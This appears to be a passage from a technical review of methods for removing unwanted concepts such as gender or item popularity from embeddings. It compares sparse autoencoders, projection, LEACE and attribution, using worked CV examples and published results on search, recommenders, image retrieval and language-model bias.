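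Their number equals the dot product of the input's embedding with the difference between the average corpus embedding and the average foil embedding, with all embeddings scaled to length 1. This difference is a direction in embedding space that an engineer could try to remove. With women's CVs as the corpus and men's as the foil, it would be a candidate for a gender direction, and the attributions would show which words move a given CV along it. But the direction comes from the two sets of examples, before anyone computes an attribution, and it includes everything else that differs between them. If most of the women in the sample were midwives and few of the men were, removing the direction could also remove much of what the embeddings encode about care work.

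## Experiments that edit embeddings

An engineer can get a candidate gender direction by subtracting the average embedding of men's CVs from that of women's. The engineer can then remove it in several ways, which can have very different effects on a CV's score. In the two-coordinate example, a CV's score is the sum of its coordinates. The CV that expresses "care work" and "female" with strength 1 each has the embedding (1.6, 0.8), so its score is 2.4.

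### Three edits of one CV

| Edit | New embedding | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | |
| Subtract the "female" part, 1 × (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | Only care work remains |
| Project out the "female" direction | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.16 | Care work is damaged |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | Part of "female" remains |

Subtraction gives the right answer here, but the engineer has to know that this CV expresses "female" with strength 1. If a CV with the same embedding expressed care work and seniority instead, the same subtraction would remove information about real experience.

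Projection, e′ = e − (e · w) w, needs only the direction. It estimates the strength of "female" with a dot product, which gives 1.6 instead of 1 because care work overlaps with "female" and adds 0.6. The edit therefore removes too much. It treats men and women alike, because a man's CV with the same care work starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0.64, −0.48), as the woman's CV does. But care work now raises a score by 0.16 instead of 1, and seniority lowers it by 0.12 instead of raising it by 1.

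Setting the second coordinate to zero leaves the man's CV at 1.0 and the woman's at 1.6, so gender still contributes 0.6 of its original 1.4.

To subtract concepts correctly, an engineer needs a set of directions and the strength of each concept in every text. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide both. Linear erasure is a projection that accounts for how the embeddings vary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

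A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a large collection of embeddings without labels. Its encoder turns an embedding e into a sparse code z, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate embedding ê:

z = TopK(W_enc e + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The code has one entry, called a latent, for each direction in the dictionary. The encoder computes the latents' values by multiplying e by a matrix and adding a constant. The top-k rule keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction paired with one latent, so ê is the sum of k directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant.

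O'Neill and colleagues trained their autoencoders to minimise

(1/d) ‖e − ê‖² + α L_aux

where d is the number of coordinates. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second deals with "dead" latents, which have not been active for a full pass through the data. It measures how well these latents could reproduce the remaining error, e − ê, and so gives them something to learn. Older designs penalise the total size of the latents instead of fixing k, which tends to make their values too small. An engineer who subtracted such a value would leave part of the concept behind.

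The encoder has to account for overlaps between directions. For the CV at (1.6, 0.8), plain dot products with the three concept directions give 1.6 for care work, 0.8 for seniority and 1.6 for "female". Decoding the two highest values gives (2.56, 1.28), which is much longer than the original embedding. Better encoder weights are (1, −0.75) for care work, (−1.33, 1) for seniority and (0, 1.25) for "female". These weights give 1, −1.33 and 1, and decoding the two highest values reproduces the embedding exactly.

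The same weights fail for a CV that expresses seniority and "female" with strength 1 each, because they give "female" a value of 2.25 instead of 1. Other weights would suit these two CVs, but no fixed weights measure "female" correctly in both kinds of CV at every strength of the concepts. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) show in *AbsTopK* that a standard encoder corresponds to a single step of an iterative method for finding sparse codes, so its answer is only approximate. More steps would give a more accurate answer but take more computation.

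To remove a concept, one sets its latent to zero. The simplest procedure then decodes the changed code, which also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds this missing part, e − ê, back after decoding. Because the decoder is linear, the result is the original embedding minus the latent's value times its direction, as in the first edit of the CV.

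### What reconstruction costs a search engine

Decoding an embedding without adding back the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct can make search worse, even before any concept is removed. Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured this effect in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* for SimLM, a model that embeds queries and passages for search. They trained autoencoders with 32 times as many latents as embedding coordinates on about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries, then searched with the reconstructed embeddings.

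In the table, the reconstruction error is a percentage of the error from always predicting the average. Search quality is the mean of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. For the last column, a language model was given nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that did not, and had to identify the one that did not, which guessing would achieve 10 per cent of the time.

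| Active latents | Reconstruction error | Search quality | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | | 0.411 | |
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 48 | 16% | 0.338 | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |

With more active latents, search improves but the individual latents become harder to interpret. Even with 128 active latents, search quality is 10 per cent below the original. An engineer who edits by decoding alone accepts this loss on every query, even those unrelated to the unwanted concept.

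The latents carry usable information about the embeddings. People who saw only short descriptions of a passage's active latents, and how strongly each was active, picked the right passage out of ten 94 per cent of the time. In at least 90 per cent of cases, they also correctly predicted which of two passages the model would rank higher. Park and colleagues then built a search index with latents in place of words. Its search quality score was 0.368, about twice the 0.183 scored by BM25, a standard word-matching method.

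### Steering a search

O'Neill and colleagues were early to apply sparse autoencoders to finished text embeddings. They used OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. To label each latent, they gave a language model the five abstracts that activated the latent most, along with some that did not activate it. A smaller language model then used the label to predict whether the latent would be active for six other abstracts. The median correlation between the smaller model's confidence and whether the latent was active was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning.

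The editing test used 50 search queries from each field. Each edit set one of the query's active latents to zero and raised an inactive one, and the new embedding was used to retrieve ten papers. A language model compared the old and new results and chose, from five options, which concepts had gained or lost weight. For comparison, a language model also rewrote the query in words. When the edited query's cosine similarity to the original was 0.75, editing latents was about 20 per cent more accurate than rewriting.

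This is good evidence that the latents can change a search in a predictable way. But O'Neill and colleagues used only latents whose labels had predicted their activity very well, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. They measured the side effects of an edit as the distance between the old and new queries, which does not show whether the retrieved papers were still useful. They also say they would like to test the rebuilt embeddings on a standard embedding benchmark.

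Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, edited embeddings from E5-large, a general-purpose model. Their sparse autoencoder had 12,288 latents, with 32 active at a time, and reconstructed 93 per cent of the variance in embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. In one example, the query was "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." When Shin and Kim set a latent labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about regulations rose.

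The ranking moved in the intended direction, but one of the sentences that rose is about permits for film crews, which would be little help to someone looking for rules on machinery. Some of the change may come from reconstruction rather than from zeroing the latent, because the steered query had been decoded. Searching with the decoded query before zeroing the latent would separate the two effects.

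Shin and Kim say that zeroing a latent removes its concept without affecting others. The average cosine between the latents' directions is only 0.04, which supports this for typical pairs, but a few pairs could still overlap strongly. Their autoencoder also uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. For the CV at (1.6, 0.8), such an autoencoder would measure "female" by its dot product, 1.6, and overestimate it just as projection does.

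### Popularity in recommendations

Recommenders often compare a user's embedding with the embeddings of items, and they tend to favour popular items. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) tried to reduce this tendency in SASRec, a model that predicts a user's next choice. They invented some users who had chosen only popular items and others who had chosen only unpopular ones. For each of 4,096 latents, they computed the difference between its average values for the two groups and divided that difference by the latent's typical spread. Their method, PopSteer, lowers latents that respond to popular items and raises those that respond to unpopular ones, with larger changes for larger differences.

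The table compares the effect of changing all 4,096 latents with that of adding random noise to them, on a film dataset and a music dataset. Long-tail coverage is the share of recommendations that come from the unpopular items. The Gini index is lower when recommendations are spread more evenly across items.

| Dataset and edit | Ranking quality (NDCG) | Long-tail coverage | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
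| Films, no edit | 0.117 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Films, PopSteer | 0.111 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Films, random noise | 0.111 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Music, no edit | 0.625 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Music, PopSteer | 0.604 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Music, random noise | 0.602 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

PopSteer made recommendations more even but lowered ranking quality by 3 to 5 per cent. Noise that lowered ranking quality by a similar amount had little effect on the Gini index. On films, changing only half the latents raised coverage to 0.53 without lowering ranking quality.

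The experiment is stronger evidence for editing embeddings than for using sparse codes. The largest improvement in film recommendations came from changing every latent, so popularity was not confined to a few of them. According to the published formula, each latent changes by the same amount for every user. With a linear decoder, this adds one fixed vector to all user embeddings. An engineer could estimate a similar vector without an autoencoder by subtracting the average embedding of one invented group from that of the other. Ahmadov and Mansoury chose comparison methods that work on recommendation scores or lists, so they didn't test this simpler option.

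### Gender in image embeddings

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) come closest to the recruiter's problem: they removed gender from CLIP embeddings of face photographs and tested both fairness and accuracy. Their select-and-project method uses labelled photographs to find the autoencoder latents whose values differ most between men and women. It trains a classifier to predict gender from those latents, then uses the classifier's weights to combine the corresponding encoder rows into one direction. Finally, it projects that direction out of the original embedding, which avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

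The unfairness measure is how far the gender balance of retrieved photographs departs from that of the whole collection (KL divergence, where 0 means no departure). The accuracy measure is how often hair colour is predicted correctly for the worst-served group, such as women with blonde hair, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | Unfairness | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
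| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero the selected latents and decode | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Same, with interpolated weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Zeroing latents, the usual way to use a sparse autoencoder, almost halved unfairness but reduced hair-colour classification accuracy for the worst-served group to near chance. Projecting out the encoder weights reduced unfairness further and harmed accuracy less, though accuracy still fell by a sixth. The interpolated version restored the accuracy but lost more than half of the gain in fairness.

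Bărbălau and colleagues report an improvement by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional use of autoencoders. The conventional method in that comparison selected latents with a linear classifier. On these photographs it scored 0.260, which means it made retrieval less fair than no edit. An existing method that projects a direction out of the text queries, without an autoencoder, scored 0.071, slightly better than select-and-project's 0.079. Combining select-and-project with another method that edits queries and uses knowledge of the task gave the lowest score, 0.010.

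It is not obvious why encoder weights should work better than decoder directions. In the two-coordinate example, the encoder weights for "female" were (0, 1.25), and projecting them out sets the second coordinate to zero. This leaves care work unchanged but keeps part of "female" in the score. The advantage that Bărbălau and colleagues found is therefore an experimental result for one model and may not hold for others. They also warn that reducing one bias can amplify another, a problem they did not address.

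### Linear erasure

If labels are available, an engineer can skip the dictionary. Early work on word embeddings projected out a single bias direction, but later studies could still recover the removed property. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead removes all the information about a label that a linear classifier could use, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, write the problem as

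minimise E ‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

where X is a random embedding, C is the label and P is the matrix that edits the embedding. Once the covariance with the label is zero, no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the embedding and always gives the most common label. The solution has a closed form:

P = I − W⁺ (WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺ W

Here Σ_XC is the covariance between the embedding and the label, W is a matrix that rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes a multiplication as far as possible. The formula rescales the embedding, projects out the directions that vary with the label, and reverses the rescaling. A constant keeps the average embedding unchanged.

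For a label with one number per text and embeddings that average zero, the edit is

e′ = e − a (aᵀΣ⁻¹e) / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

where a is the covariance with the label and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Like ordinary projection, it subtracts a multiple of one direction. The difference is that the multiple depends on how the embeddings vary.

Suppose the three concepts in the example are uncorrelated across CVs, so that a points along (0.6, 0.8). If care work and seniority vary equally, LEACE gives (0.64, −0.48), the same as projection. If the standard deviation of care work is four times that of seniority, LEACE gives about (0.97, −0.05), with a score of 0.92. Seniority then changes the second coordinate little, so LEACE attributes most of that coordinate to gender and comes close to the correct answer of (1, 0). If instead "female" and care work always occur together with equal strength,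 a points along (1.6, 0.8) and LEACE reduces the CV's embedding to (0, 0), erasing the care work as well.

Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove either a document's source or its language from the embeddings of ten text-embedding models. They clustered bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles by topic. Before erasure, the clusters partly reflected where the documents came from. Erasing the source increased purity, the degree to which each cluster contains a single topic, for every model, from between 0.21 and 0.33 to between 0.30 and 0.48. In one multilingual search, erasing language increased the share of documents whose counterpart in another language came first, from 18 to 83 per cent. Fan and colleagues also report that the edit caused no loss on a standard retrieval benchmark with unrelated texts.

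These results are much better than those for gender in photographs, partly because the task is easier. Source and language are nuisances when searching for topics, so removing them helps. Gender, however, may be correlated with hair colour in photographs or with experience in CVs. Fan and colleagues' derivation assumes that the unwanted property is uncorrelated with the content. They caution that the edit can distort the remaining content when the two depend on each other, and that it does not remove unwanted properties that have no labels.

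LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose women's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. Gender has zero covariance with each coordinate, so LEACE changes nothing, yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. After erasure, a score that is a weighted sum of coordinates has the same average for both sexes, but one sex could still dominate the top ten. With weights of (1, 1), every man scores 0, while half the women score 2 and half score −2.

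*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also tries to remove such information, including gender from short biographies. Removing a few dimensions made the information much harder to recover, but strong erasure often required removing a large part of the space, which can make the embeddings less useful. Two competing methods erased gender more thoroughly but reduced accuracy on the main task.

### Latents that split, merge or go missing

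Sparse autoencoders have a potential advantage over LEACE because they can produce thousands of directions without labels. But to remove an unwanted concept with one, an engineer has to find every latent that carries it, which is difficult for several reasons.

A concept can be split across several latents. O'Neill and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes and found that a latent in a small one often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Within a single autoencoder, they also found families, typically of five to seven latents, in which one general latent accompanies several specific ones. An autoencoder trained on CVs might have a general latent for "female" and others for women's sport or maternity leave, and zeroing the general one would leave the rest. O'Neill and colleagues tried changing whole families at once. Lowering a family's activations worked better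 than rewriting the query, but raising them did not.

Latents can also merge concepts, or one latent can absorb part of another. The top-k rule favors codes that need few latents. If many of the CVs are from midwives, the autoencoder may learn a "midwife" latent whose direction, (1.6, 0.8), already includes "female". The separate "female" latent then stays inactive for midwives. Setting it to zero leaves the score at 2.4, although the same edit works on other women's CVs. Some latents combine unrelated things. One of Shin and Kim's latents responds to a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, all called Ajax.

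Zhu and colleagues point out that standard latents cannot be negative, so a single latent can't represent "male" at one end and "female" at the other. The autoencoder has to use separate latents or leave one side out. If an engineer removes only "female", men's CVs still have an active "male" latent and women's do not, so the embeddings still reveal gender. Zhu and colleagues propose an alternative, AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. In one example, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

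Paulo and Belrose found that most latents in a large autoencoder changed with the random seed used in training, so an engineer who retrains the autoencoder may have to search for the gender latents again.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to the language model Gemma 3. The applications in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved applicants with names typical of White Americans and those with names typical of Black Americans at almost the same rate (27.3 and 27.1 per cent). Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the model's internal activations for one application in each pair from those for the other, and averaged the differences into a single vector.

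Adding a large multiple of this vector at the middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into refusals. Vectors made from pairs of names within the same racial group had much less effect. Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned refusals into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, steering mainly affected the decisions for Black-associated names.

Tripathy and Buckmann also ran ready-made sparse autoencoders on four layers of Gemma 3 and looked for latents that differed between the paired applications. The latents that differed most had no recognisable connection with race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race may be spread over many latents, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 may be too small to include it.

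The steering experiment added up to 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces. It shows that this direction can change decisions, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it normally does not. Still, subtracting averages found a direction that affects decisions, even though the autoencoders yielded no latent to remove. Gemma 3 is a text generator, and an autoencoder trained on finished embeddings of mortgage applications might do better.

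### Simple baselines and the replies

Steering experiments on language models have raised the same doubt. *AxBench* (2025) compared methods for making a model bring a given concept into its answers. Even simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Bărbălau and colleagues list further negative results. In one, autoencoders were worse than linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests unlike those in training. In another, by Farrell and colleagues, setting latents to zero did not make a model forget a topic, and stronger changes to several latents had side effects at least as large as those of existing methods.

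Jørgensen and Hansen reply that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because it relied on poor labels, which language models had written after reading texts that activated each latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept a latent only if it was active for most posts with a tag and few others, and had a measurable effect on the model's output. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them. With these changes, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small number of additional weights, but still worse than prompting.

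This shows that many of the latents do control the concept they detect, but it supports the method as a whole less strongly. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so an engineer with a particular concept in mind could still find no latent for it. Their procedure also needs labelled texts, and an engineer who has those can subtract the averages of the two groups, which takes far less compute than training an autoencoder.

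Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to disallowing negative values. In their tests on four language models, AbsTopK matched or exceeded subtracting averages, a method that uses labels. Prompting was the best method in AxBench, but it has no close equivalent for a stored embedding, so its success there is less relevant to search engines than that of simple directions.

Some of the disagreement is about method. Researchers may informally supervise an autoencoder by adjusting it until its latents look sensible. The debiasing experiments use supervision openly. Bărbălau and colleagues needed photographs labelled by gender, and Ahmadov and Mansoury needed two groups of invented users. Such methods should be compared with another method given the same labels, such as LEACE.

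When a method learns directions from labels, a flexible search in a space with many dimensions can find a direction that correlates with almost any label, even in a network with random weights. Testing the direction on new texts and comparing it with a control guards against this. Ahmadov and Mansoury use random noise as the control, and Tripathy and Buckmann use pairs of names from the same group.

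### Attribution over latents

An engineer with a dictionary can use SHAP to score latents instead of words or coordinates. For a linear classifier with weights w and a baseline of zero, the attribution of latent i is

φᵢ = zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where zᵢ is the latent's value and dᵢ its direction. For the CV at (1.6, 0.8), care work gets 1.0 and "female" gets 1.4. These are also the amounts by which the score would fall if one subtracted each part, so the attribution now predicts the effect of an edit.

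Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used attributions to decide which latents to remove from Gemma 2, a language model. They wanted it to stop associating professions with race or gender while still recognising which names are typical of which group. They used Integrated Gradients to rank the latents in each layer by their effect on an answer, then set the top ones to zero. This reduced stereotypes about race and gender, and the model still recognised the names. For example, removing the latents with the highest attributions in a task about gender and names lowered the measure of bias about professions by 6 per cent.

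The same procedure increased bias on the task of matching professions with education levels, where choosing latents by their correlation with the category worked better. Attributions are therefore an unreliable guide to which latents to remove, even with a good dictionary, and the engineer has to test each edit.

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) used attribution over latents to explain predictions of Alzheimer's disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of ModernBERT, a text classifier, and applied six attribution methods to its latents, including a gradient-based version of SHAP. To find which words activated the important latents, they multiplied each latent's attribution by the rate at which the latent changes with the input, and summed the products.

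They expected attributions to be more stable over latents than over the model's own activations. One standard method scored 5.61 on a measure of instability with the original activations and 5.63 with latents, so the change made almost no difference. They also trained a further network, partly for stability, that combined all six methods. It scored 1.62 over latents and 5.05 without the autoencoder. The latents therefore helped only when combined with that network, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

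The framework connects words to latents and latents to a diagnosis, but any direction an engineer could edit comes from the autoencoder's decoder. If the decoder had merged care work and "female" into one "midwife" latent, that latent would receive the full 2.4. The attributions would still add up to the score, so they would not show that the dictionary is wrong.
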